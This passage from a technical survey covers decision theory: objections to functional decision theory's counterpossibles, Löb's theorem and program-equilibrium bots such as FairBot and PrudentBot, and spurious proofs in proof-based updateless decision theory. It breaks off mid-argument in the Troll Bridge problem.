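The supposition also covers every other agent that follows FDT, including dead ones. Schwarz imagines someone who is sure that having children would make them miserable, and who has reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had advised against having children, they might well not exist, and they would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells them to have children, although they already exist.

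### Which algorithm counts as mine

Schwarz sees no reason why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is true of some possible agents and false of others. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024) develops a similar idea by separating two readings of "my decision algorithm".

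On the *de re* reading, "my decision algorithm" names the function that the agent actually uses, and that function could not have returned anything else. On the *de dicto* reading, it means whichever function the agent uses in the situation under discussion. Similarly, if a room has eight chairs, the number of chairs could have been nine, but the number eight could not have been nine. For an agent that actually one-boxes, the *de dicto* reading of "my decision algorithm returns two-boxing" therefore describes a possible situation in which the agent has a different algorithm.

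Kocurek, who favours CDT but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument, thinks the *de dicto* reading is arguably enough to produce them. On that reading, FDT still recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, for example. The reading also suits most people better, because they don't know which algorithm they use, and their expected values ought to reflect that uncertainty.

Given some modest assumptions, the two readings are equivalent for an agent that meets a condition Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let *f* be the function the agent actually uses, and *F* whichever function it uses in the situation it is considering. The condition is that the agent is certain that *F* is *f*, both when it supposes that *F* returns *a* and when it supposes that *f* returns *a*. People rarely meet this condition, though Kocurek allows that someone might after years of therapy or a series of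 brain scans, as might a decision theorist who is sure of following a theory whatever it recommends. An artificial agent that can read its own source code is more likely to meet it, and for such an agent the supposition may be impossible on either reading.

Knowing one's algorithm is not enough to satisfy the condition, since people who know they are right-handed can easily suppose that they are left-handed. Supposing that the algorithm returns a different output is impossible only if the agent also holds its knowledge fixed while supposing it, and Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why the agent should do so.

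They come close to a reason when they reject a variant of FDT in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different function. They say the predictor forecasts the function the agent really has, so the agent would still have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like another. This seems wrong for a predictor that studies the agent before making its forecast, because an agent with a different function would have given it something different to study. But it is right for a copy with a separate origin. If aliens happened to write the same program as the agent's, their program would presumably have been the same even if the agent had run on a different one. On the *de dicto* reading, the agent should therefore defect against the alien copy. Anyone who wants it to cooperate still seems to need the impossible supposition.

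### Changing what the words mean

Kocurek's other reply accepts the impossible supposition but denies that it makes the probabilities incoherent. An intuitionist, for example, is a logician who does not accept "A or not A" for every A. A theorist who uses classical logic can still describe the intuitionist's beliefs. In that description, the intuitionist's sentence "A or not A" may have a probability below 1, because the intuitionist means something different by "or" and "not". The probabilities remain coherent because the axioms of probability govern only the theorist's "or" and "not", and the theorist's own "A or not A" still has probability 1.

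The distinction between the agent's language and the theorist's also explains how an agent can suppose a contradiction without violating the probability axioms. An agent that supposes "A and not A" gives probability 1 to that sentence in its own language, where the words have some non-standard meaning. The contradiction as the theorist would state it still has probability 0.

On this view, reasoning about the impossible is reasoning about other ways of interpreting one's words. To test a counterpossible, the agent considers pairs of an interpretation and a possible world that make the "if" part true, and checks whether they also make the "then" part true. Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak showed in 2021 that, for a simple language of propositions and counterfactuals, this method produces the same logic as a theory with impossible worlds.

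Coherent probabilities can still be the wrong ones for making a choice. Suppose *f* returns one-boxing, and the agent reinterprets "*f*" to mean a different function *g* that returns two-boxing. In one world, the agent runs *g* but the predictor simulated the original function, so the box is full and two-boxing pays $1,001,000. In another, the predictor simulated *g* too, and two-boxing pays $1,000. Under the new interpretation, "*f* returns two-boxing" is true in both worlds, and the axioms of probability give no basis for choosing between them.

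Kocurek concedes that this is not a complete theory. People consider only a few reasonable interpretations out of a vast range, and which ones are reasonable depends on context. He thinks there is arguably no single graph or ordering of worlds that works in every case. Designers might tailor one to each application, or artificial agents might learn which ones tend to bring them the most utility. But he would prefer an account of how an agent should assign probabilities to counterpossibles.

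### A restatement and some replies

In 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog restated the objection more bluntly in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. A realistic predictor does not run the agent's exact algorithm, so its program is a different mathematical function. FDT's recommendation then depends on how one necessary truth would differ if another were different, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact about this. If so, FDT yields no recommendation in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

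FDT's defenders could instead appeal to evidence and ask what the agent would expect to get if it learned that its algorithm one-boxes. But learning this would also be evidence that the agent has a gene for one-boxing, and FDT is supposed to ignore such evidence. They could count only evidence about other algorithms, but Bentham's Bulldog gives a counterexample to that too. Suppose an algorithm checks whether people have a certain lesion, and makes those who have it less healthy and more likely to smoke. Smoking is now evidence about another algorithm's output, so the agent would refrain from smoking, though its choice has no effect on whether it has the lesion.

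One reader replied that David Chalmers's account of how physical systems implement computations could settle whether two systems run the same algorithm. The reader may be right, but the account does not cover how a different algorithm would respond.

Another reply derives the connection step by step. Two players run the same program, written in programming languages that differ only in having capital and small letters swapped. One player sits in a red room and the other in a blue room. The derivation assumes the program cooperates in the red room, so some sequence of steps leads to that result. If the program treats the colours alike, swapping "red" and "blue" throughout gives a valid sequence for the blue room. Translating the program between the languages never changes its behaviour, so the other player cooperates as well.

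This argument uses no statistics and applies to programs whose text and inputs differ. But if the program defects, the assumption that it cooperates is false, and a longer derivation from that assumption could reach any conclusion. A defender of the argument therefore needs a reason to stop at the sensible derivations.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT has the same problem, because a deterministic CDT agent imagines acts that it cannot take. Schwarz answers that supposing someone takes one box just means supposing that their decision function returns one-boxing, which is possible if they could have had a different function. He is right that CDT doesn't have to suppose anything mathematically impossible here, but it still depends on which possible worlds count as most similar to ours, and that can be vague.

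### Doing without logical counterfactuals

In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor proposes giving up such suppositions. She imagines a robot that learns its source code is A, believes it can do either X or Y, and does X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. To maintain that it could have done Y, it seems to have to suppose a world in which A returns Y. Taylor thinks nobody can reason about such a world for long without reaching a contradiction.

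One of her alternatives is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. Before acting, the robot doesn't know what it will do. It can consider ordinary "if ... then" statements, which are false only when the first part is true and the second false, and choose based on the ones it can establish. Once it knows that it did X, every statement that begins "if I did Y" is trivially true.

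The drawback is that the options then depend on the observer. An observer with more computing power may already know what the robot will do, and so would find it hard to judge whether the robot chose well. If an agent becomes certain of its act too early, that certainty can also be self-fulfilling.

Taylor prefers her other alternative, policy-dependent source code. A policy maps everything an agent might observe to what it would do, and one program cannot implement two policies. If the robot had done Y on seeing the code A, its code would have been something else, perhaps B, and it would not have seen that its code was A. Every world it considers is then consistent. But the robot has to accept that what it saw earlier depends on what it does later. If its code had been B, its programmers would have written B, and something about them or their circumstances would have been different.

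A commenter objected that these other worlds might be too different from the real one to be a good guide. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left, which pays 10, and right, which pays 5. After a long run of such choices, only an odd program would go right, and it might exist only in an odd world where going right pays 100. The agent could then go right because of a reward that the real world does not offer. The commenter also loosely sketched a case in which the agent keeps going right about one time in ten and never learns to stop.

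Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals are even stranger, because they require a program that always picks the best option to pick the right-hand option when the left-hand one is obviously better, and that it is easier to believe the agent runs some other program. But the objection was that payoffs in a very different world are irrelevant to the decision, and a world that is easy to believe in can still have irrelevant payoffs.

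Taylor expects her approach to have a lot in common with EDT, since both treat a choice as evidence of what sort of agent one is. This doesn't resolve the case of the alien copy, because even if defecting would mean that the agent had different code, the agent still has to decide whether the aliens would have had different code too.

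## Mutual dependence solved in provability logic

When two programs respond directly to each other's acts, their rules can allow several outcomes or none. Neither problem arises if the programs instead act on what they can prove about each other. Provability logic, which logicians developed in the 1970s, shows that the equations for such programs have exactly one solution and gives a way to compute it.

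### The box and Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, can express statements about its own proofs, because a proof is a finite string of symbols and we can code such a string as a number. Logicians write □*A* for "PA proves *A*". They also write → for "if ... then", ↔ for "if and only if", ¬ for "not", and ⊥ for a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1. The box obeys three rules:

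1. If PA proves *A*, then PA proves □*A*.
2. PA proves □(*A* → *B*) → (□*A* → □*B*).
3. PA proves □*A* → □□*A*.

The axioms do not include □*A* → *A*. Whatever PA proves about the numbers is true, but by Löb's theorem PA can prove □*A* → *A* only if it already proves *A*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces the theorem to a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952 about sentences that assert their own provability. Three years later, Löb answered that PA proves all of them.

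*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis were false and PA could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, it is true", then PA would also prove the false hypothesis.

The usual proof of the theorem relies on a self-referential sentence. Suppose PA proves □*A* → *A*. By a standard result called the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → *A*. PA can then reason as follows:

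1. By rules 1 and 2, □ψ implies □(□ψ → *A*), which implies □□ψ → □*A*.
2. By rule 3, □ψ implies □□ψ, so □ψ implies □*A*.
3. By assumption, □*A* implies *A*, so □ψ implies *A*.
4. Step 3 is equivalent to ψ. So PA has proved ψ, and by rule 1 it proves □ψ.
5. *A* follows from steps 3 and 4.

### Solving the equations level by level

The diagonal lemma also provides a sentence *p* that PA proves equivalent to ¬□*p*, or "PA does not prove *p*". We can treat *p* ↔ ¬□*p* as an equation that this sentence solves. In 1975, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved a fixed-point theorem for such equations. If every *p* in a formula *A*(*p*) of provability logic is inside a box, then there is a sentence *B* that does not contain *p* such that PA proves *B* ↔ *A*(*B*), and any other solution is provably equivalent to *B*. The theorem does not cover the liar's equation, *p* ↔ ¬*p*, because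 its *p* is not inside a box.

We can find the solution by working out truth values one level at a time, starting from level 0. At level *n*, □*A* is true if *A* is true at every level below *n*. There are no levels below 0, so every boxed sentence is true at level 0, including □⊥. "Not", "and" and "if" work as usual. Every *p* on the right-hand side is inside a box, so the value of *p* at each level depends only on values already computed at lower levels.

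For *p* ↔ ¬□*p*, the calculation goes:

- Level 0: □*p* is true, so *p* is false.
- Level 1: *p* was false at level 0, so □*p* is false and *p* is true.
- Level 2 and above: *p* was false at level 0, so □*p* is still false and *p* is still true.

The sentence ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent, is also false at level 0 and true from level 1 on, so it is the solution.

The truth value of such a sentence is constant from some level onward. PA proves the sentence if it is true at every level, and the sentence is actually true if it is true at all sufficiently high levels. Level 0 describes a situation in which PA is inconsistent, and the next few levels describe milder failures of the same kind. If PA's theorems are true, none of these failures occurs. So PA is consistent but cannot prove that it is, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

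### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an act. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, one such pair is two copies of CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 3, and a player who submitted anything else would get at most 1. But CliqueBot defects even against a copy of itself with one comment added to the code.

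Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replace the comparison of code with a search for proofs. Their FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. For two FairBots playing each other, let *a* be the sentence "the first cooperates" and *b* "the second cooperates", so that *a* ↔ □*b* and *b* ↔ □*a*. At level 0, both boxed sentences are true, so both programs cooperate. At level 1, both boxed sentences are true again because both programs cooperated at level 0, and the same happens at every higher level. Both FairBots therefore cooperate, and PA can prove it.

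Vladimir Slepnev first showed this using Löb's theorem. If PA proves *a* and *b*, then it proves each of them, so both programs cooperate. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □(*a* and *b*) → (*a* and *b*). By Löb's theorem, it then proves that both cooperate. The two programs don't need the same code. They can be in different programming languages, or even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems include a common one in which the argument works.

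FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It cooperates only if PA proves that the other program will cooperate, and PA does not prove falsehoods. A pair of FairBots is therefore a program equilibrium.

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses the default by cooperating unless it can prove that the other program defects. For two CupodBots, the equations are *a* ↔ ¬□¬*b* and *b* ↔ ¬□¬*a*. At level 0, both boxed sentences are true, so both programs defect. At level 1, the boxed sentences are true again because both programs defected at level 0. The same reasoning applies at every higher level, so CupodBot defects against its copy even though its default sounds more generous.

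The same method works when the two programs differ. In a match between a FairBot and a CupodBot, *a* ↔ □*b* and *b* ↔ ¬□¬*a*. The table gives the act at each level, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each FairBot against the other | C | C | C | C |
| Each CupodBot against the other | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot against CupodBot | C | D | D | D |
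| CupodBot against FairBot | D | C | C | C |

So FairBot defects while CupodBot cooperates, and FairBot gets a payoff of 5. PA can prove neither fact, because each is false at level 0. Each bot acts as it does because it has no proof of what the other does.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so FairBot gets 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw. They say almost anything could count as a CooperateBot if described the right way. For example, a cold virus could be said to "choose" not to mutate and put its host in hospital, but nobody thinks the host should cooperate in return by infecting friends.

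Their PrudentBot cooperates with a program X if it finds two proofs:

1. a proof in PA that X cooperates with PrudentBot
2. a proof in PA+1 that X defects against DefectBot, which defects against everyone

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, ¬□⊥. "PA+1 proves *A*" is therefore equivalent to □(¬□⊥ → *A*), and we can apply the level method to it. The last row below covers a variant of PrudentBot that looks for both proofs in PA.

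| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| The PA-only variant against itself | C | D | D | D |

The first row shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. If PA were inconsistent, PrudentBot would find a proof of anything and cooperate even with DefectBot. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and the PA-only variant never finds its second proof when it plays itself. PA+1 can prove that PA is consistent, so the second condition holds at every level. This leaves the equation *p* ↔ □*p*, and PrudentBot cooperates with its copy. It cooperates with FairBot for the same reason, and is unexploitable because PA proves no falsehoods.

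PrudentBot and FairBot are examples of what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A formula of provability logic determines how each one acts. The formula refers only to what is provable about how the opponent acts towards the agent and towards some simpler modal agents. A modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that they always act alike. It can therefore cooperate with a program whose code differs from its own, without anyone having to decide whether the two run the same algorithm.

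To cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot, a modal agent must consider how its opponent acts towards some third program, as PrudentBot does with DefectBot. Suppose an agent considers only what is provable about how its opponent acts towards it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent. CooperateBot provably does so too, so the agent cannot distinguish the two and must cooperate with both.

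PrudentBot is not the best possible program, and it is hard to say what "best" would mean. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against the programs that seem sensible. For any two modal agents that do not always act alike, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Another problem is WaitFairBot, a family of programs whose *K*th member defects at every level up to *K* and then acts like FairBot. Barasz and colleagues report that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot does not reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once *K* is large enough.

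### Limits on the length of proofs

Nobody can run FairBot as defined, because it may have to search through infinitely many proofs before it can defect. Critch's version, FairBot_k, considers only proofs of fewer than *k* characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. Two copies defect if *k* is tiny but cooperate once *k* is large enough. The cooperation is surprising because each copy seems to be waiting for the other to move first, which suggests that both searches will fail however large *k* is. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do when *k* is huge, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

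The proof needs a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy". Suppose PA proves that for every *k*, if PA has a proof of *p*(*k*) within *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. If *f* grows fast enough, PA proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

How fast *f* has to grow depends on two costs:

- Naming *k*: PA can go through the argument once for all *k*, in a proof of fixed length. Applying the result to a particular *k* means writing *k* down, which takes about log *k* characters in binary. (The usual notation of PA writes 5 as five successor symbols followed by 0. In that notation, naming *k* would use up FairBot_k's whole allowance.)
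- Proving that proofs exist: Suppose a sentence has a proof of *n* characters. PA may need more than *n* characters to prove that such a proof exists. Let *E*(*n*) be a length that always suffices.

The theorem requires *f*(*k*) to outgrow *E*(*c* log *k*) for every constant *c*. Critch expects *E*(*n*) to be roughly proportional to *n* in a well-designed proof system, in which case *f* only has to outgrow log *k*. For FairBot_k, *f*(*k*) is about *k*, which is far more than enough. The theorem does not specify how large the threshold is.

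A second theorem covers programs that differ from each other. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, within a length limit of *k* plus an allowance that depends on the length of the opponent's code. The programs can otherwise differ in any way. If the allowance grows fast enough with that length and both values of *k* are large, the programs cooperate with each other.

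The match between a bounded FairBot and a bounded CupodBot was an open problem until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled it with what they call a transposition argument. They checked their results in Lean 4, a program that verifies proofs. Such an argument is possible because swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns FairBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into FairBot. Suppose both have the same length limit and FairBot finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates. Swapping the labels in that proof gives an equally long proof that FairBot defects. But FairBot cooperates when it finds the first proof, so the second would prove something false, and a sound proof system can contain neither. FairBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, as they do without length limits.

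### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem needs the extra sentence ψ and the rule that □*A* implies □□*A*. James Payor found a lemma that needs neither: if PA proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then PA proves *x*. The proof is short:

1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*) is true whatever *x* is.
2. So □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), by rules 1 and 2 for the box.
3. By assumption, □(□*x* → *x*) implies *x*, so □*x* → *x*.
4. PA has now proved □*x* → *x*, so it proves □(□*x* → *x*).
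5. By the assumption again, *x*.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, *x* stands for "everyone in the group cooperates". The group is trustworthy, in a narrow sense, if verifying that it will cooperate would be enough to make it cooperate (□*x* → *x*). By the lemma, a group whose members cooperate once they have verified its trustworthiness will cooperate.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, which Critch posted in 2023, applies the lemma to three agents that may use different proof systems, each extending PA. Each agent cooperates if it can prove that the whole group cooperates whenever all three systems prove that the whole group cooperates. All three therefore cooperate. The proof takes about 6 lines, compared with about 18 for an argument that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

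For two players, let *A* be "Alice cooperates" and *B* "Bob cooperates". A Payor-style Alice follows the rule *A* ↔ □(□*A* → *B*), so she cooperates if she can prove that Bob would cooperate given a proof that she does. Readers of the post showed that in PA this is equivalent to FairBot's rule, *A* ↔ □*B*, though it sounds closer to making a choice. The lemma therefore doesn't change which matches end in cooperation in PA, but it offers a shorter argument that also works in logics where Löb's theorem fails, including some that handle probabilities.

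### Ending the regress by simulation

A program can also try to predict its opponent by running it. Two programs that do this would normally run each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) avoids this with a program called εGroundedFairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program to see how it plays against εGroundedFairBot, and copies that move.

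If two copies meet, each simulated program stops the chain with probability ε. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, after 1/ε runs on average, or 100 runs if ε is 1%. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it does the same, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate. An opponent that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4ε on average, which is less than 3 if ε is small. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

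This method does not require proofs about the opponent, which may be impossible to find if the opponent is something like a large neural network. But the program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, and it always cooperates with CooperateBot.

Oesterheld later wrote *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) on how such programs fare against each other. A short argument suggests that εGroundedFairBot and FairBot cooperate. If FairBot cooperates, then εGroundedFairBot is certain to cooperate, because it either does so outright or copies FairBot. So if PA proves that FairBot cooperates, it also proves that εGroundedFairBot does, and FairBot then cooperates. By Löb's theorem, FairBot cooperates. (FairBot needs a length limit here, since its opponent has to be able to run it.)

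With three players, the simulations may multiply forever. If every program runs each of its two opponents with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that a program could simulate one opponent chosen at random, but then it may not know whom to punish. If the first player simulates the second and sees it defect, the second may have defected only to punish the third.

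Their solution gives the programs a shared sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to pick a number of rounds *T*, and if *T* is 0 it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs with the first few random numbers removed, which puts the simulated programs at earlier rounds. So no chain of simulations can be longer than *T*, and the program can read the whole history of play before it acts.

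In equilibrium, players using these programs can get any achievable set of average payoffs in which each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. Without shared random numbers, programs that work by simulation can't reach every outcome that programs like CliqueBot can, and it is still not known which outcomes they can reach.

### Defecting programs and the option of defecting

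The account is complete for someone deciding which program to submit, because each possible program gives a definite outcome against a given opponent and the person can compare those outcomes. The comparison does not require logical dependence, because the opponent reads the submitted program. A CDT agent that knew it was facing FairBot would therefore submit a program that cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues also define games in which each program receives only a probability distribution over what the opponent might have submitted. If that distribution is the same whatever the opponent submits, it gives no information about the opponent, and the game is again an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

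A program that is already running is in a different position. Critch points out that its opponent may have predicted its cooperative output from the source code before the program produces it. The program benefits through that prediction, so the output itself does not cause the benefit. To choose its output for a reason, the program has to know what the opponent would have done if the output had been different.

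The equations do not determine what CupodBot would do if a given program defected against it. DefectBot and FairBot both defect against CupodBot, but CupodBot defects against DefectBot and cooperates with FairBot, because it can prove only that DefectBot defects. The question therefore has two possible answers, depending on which defecting program is substituted for the given one.

PrudentBot avoids this by using DefectBot as a stand-in for itself, but the stand-in can mislead it. For example, an opponent might recognise DefectBot's code and defect against it, but cooperate with every other program. PrudentBot would then find both of its proofs and cooperate, which would earn it 3. It would have earned 5 by defecting, because the opponent would still have cooperated.

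FairBot's definition contains no payoffs, so two FairBots would cooperate even in a game where mutual cooperation was the worst result for both. Likewise, two CupodBots would defect against each other even if mutual defection were the worst result. In each case, the outcome depends on which act the programmer made the default, not on the payoffs. In the comments on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Payor objects to Löbian proofs for a related reason. He wants agents to see that mutual cooperation is possible and to choose it, based on correct reasoning about how their acts affect their opponents.

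Payor first tried to express "if Alice cooperated, Bob would too" as *A* → *B*. But *A* → *B* is true whenever Alice defects, because an act the agent does not take implies every outcome, as the blogger cousin_it notes in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2017). Payor's rule uses □*A* → *B* instead, which is safer. To prove it vacuously, Alice would have to prove ¬□*A*, which says that PA has no proof that she cooperates. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable in PA. Payor suggests that the construction may work only because two oddities cancel out.

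## Agents that search for proofs about their own actions

Unlike FairBot, an agent using proof-based updateless decision theory (UDT) has a reason to prefer one act to another. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I do *a*, I get *u*" and does the act with the highest payoff it can prove.

### An agent that proves what its acts lead to

Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it) described such an agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), using an idea he had developed with Vladimir Nesov. The world is a program U() that returns a payoff. The agent is a program A() that runs as part of U() and has the source code of both. It also has a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can determine whether any program will stop, so it can find out whether Peano arithmetic (PA) proves a given sentence.

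In Newcomb's problem, U() runs A() once to fill the opaque box and again to make the choice. The code of U() is enough to prove two conditionals:

- If A() one-boxes, U() returns 1,000,000.
- If A() two-boxes, U() returns 1,000.

An agent that compares these two payoffs will one-box. It doesn't need a graph of logical facts, and nobody has to tell it where its copies are. Soares and Fallenstein count this as an advantage of the approach, because a proof about what U() returns has to account for every occurrence of A().

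The predictor doesn't have to run the agent. Suppose it fills the box exactly when PA proves that the agent will one-box. The simplest agent that cousin_it considers does an act if PA proves that the act leads to some desired outcome. Here, it one-boxes if PA proves "if I one-box, the box is full", and otherwise two-boxes. Let *a* be "the agent one-boxes". The box is full if □*a* is true, so the agent's rule is *a* ↔ □(*a* → □*a*). PA can reason as follows:

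1. Suppose □*a*.
2. Then □□*a*, by the third rule for the box.
3. If PA proves □*a*, it also proves *a* → □*a*, so □(*a* → □*a*).
4. By the agent's rule, *a*.

So PA proves □*a* → *a*, and by Löb's theorem it proves *a*. The predictor finds the proof and fills the box, and the agent gets the million. This agent cares only whether the box is full and ignores the other $1,000. When a formula of provability logic replaces the agent's program in this way, the theory is called modal UDT. We can then work out what the agent does level by level, as with FairBot.

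### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It spends a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*", where *x* is greater than *y*. If it finds a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. The agent receives whichever bill it takes, so the search looks certain to fail.

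It succeeds if the agent searches for long enough. Let *P* be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose PA proves *P*.
2. The agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of *P* is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of *P* is vacuously true.
5. So if PA proves *P*, then *P* is true.
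6. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □*P* → *P*. By Löb's theorem, it proves *P*.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and *P* is true. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would bring nothing, but that conditional holds only because the agent rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof and the wider problem spurious counterfactuals. Thinking longer does not help the agent, because the proof contains no mistake.

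One might blame the agent's design, since it takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't. An agent that treated both bills the same way would look for any proofs about what its acts lead to and choose the act with the better result. Its choice would then depend on which proofs it finds first. If it starts with short proofs, it takes the $10, because it can quickly prove from the code of U() what each bill is worth.

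But starting with short proofs is not always safe. Benja Fallenstein first saw that spurious proofs could mislead a UDT agent, and cousin_it gave a worked example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). The agent checks a proof supplied by another program, Q, and if the proof is valid and shows that some act is best, the agent does that act. Act 1 yields 5 and any other act yields 10. Q searches only for a proof that act 1 yields 5 and that other acts yield at most 5. Such a proof would make the agent choose act 1, which would make the proved statement true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The agent therefore gets 5 instead of 10, even though the proof is valid, because Q ignores all the ordinary proofs.

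A search could also be badly behaved by accident. If the world runs a long computation before it returns the 10, the ordinary proof that act 2 is best has to include that computation. The spurious proof doesn't have to, so an agent that looks at short proofs first may find it first.

Real agents are never certain of their situation or their hardware, but this uncertainty often doesn't help. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same argument within that 95%. Some readers of cousin_it's posts suggested giving the agent a small chance of acting at random, so that it could not rule out any act. But in Newcomb's problem the agent runs twice. If one random event affects both runs, the agent in effect learns from the problem's setup where its copies are. If each run has its own random event, a random choice in one doesn't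 change the other, and cousin_it replied that the agent then reasons much as CDT does.

### Two repairs

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* includes a rule, which cousin_it calls playing chicken with the universe, to prevent spurious proofs. Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately. This would make a theorem of PA false, so if PA's theorems are true, PA never proves that the agent will not take an action, and the rule never triggers one.

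The rule breaks the argument in the five-and-ten problem at step 2. PA easily proves "if I take the $10, I get $10". If it also proved *P*, then taking the $10 would pay both $10 and $0, so PA would prove that the agent does not take the $10. The rule would then make the agent take it, and *P* would be false. For the same reason, in Newcomb's problem PA cannot prove both that one-boxing pays a million and that it pays some other amount.

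Soares and Fallenstein describe a version without an explicit chicken rule. The agent goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and takes the first action that PA proves will lead to the payoff it is considering. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, it first looks for a proof that some action yields 5 and finds none. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 3, and cooperates.

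This order of search has much the same effect as the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent would not do *a*, it would also prove that *a* leads to the best payoff on the list, since a false supposition implies anything. The agent would then do *a*, contradicting the theorem, or do some other act that provably leads to the best payoff. So, as Fallenstein observed in the comments on cousin_it's modal version, the agent either gets the best possible payoff or finds no spurious proofs. Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* shows that, for simple agents that know their own search order, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour.

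The protection covers only an agent reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always chooses Low from the options High, Med and Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1. The same procedure may answer Med when asked for that program's best option. PA proves that the program doesn't choose Med, and therefore proves that if the program did choose Med, it would get 3.

Agents with either repair also miss the million when the predictor fills the box only if PA proves that they will one-box. An agent that plays chicken avoids spurious proofs by ensuring that PA cannot prove it won't two-box. PA therefore cannot prove that it will one-box, and the box stays empty. For the agent that starts with the best payoff, suppose PA proved that it would one-box. The predictor would fill the box, and PA would also prove "if I two-box, I get $1,001,000". The agent would find that proof first, because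 it checks the highest payoff first, and would take both boxes, so PA cannot have proved that it would one-box. The simplest agent avoided this only because it never looked for the extra $1,000.

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule ensures that PA never rules out an act, but the situations in which the agent does the act may still not be sensible to consider. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a problem, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, where this happens.

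An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. The payoffs are:

- +10 if the agent crosses and PA is consistent
- −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent
- 0 if the agent stays

The agent does whichever act has the highest provable payoff. It can easily prove that staying pays 0, so it crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays +10. Let *B* be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

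1. Suppose PA proves *B*, and suppose the agent crosses.
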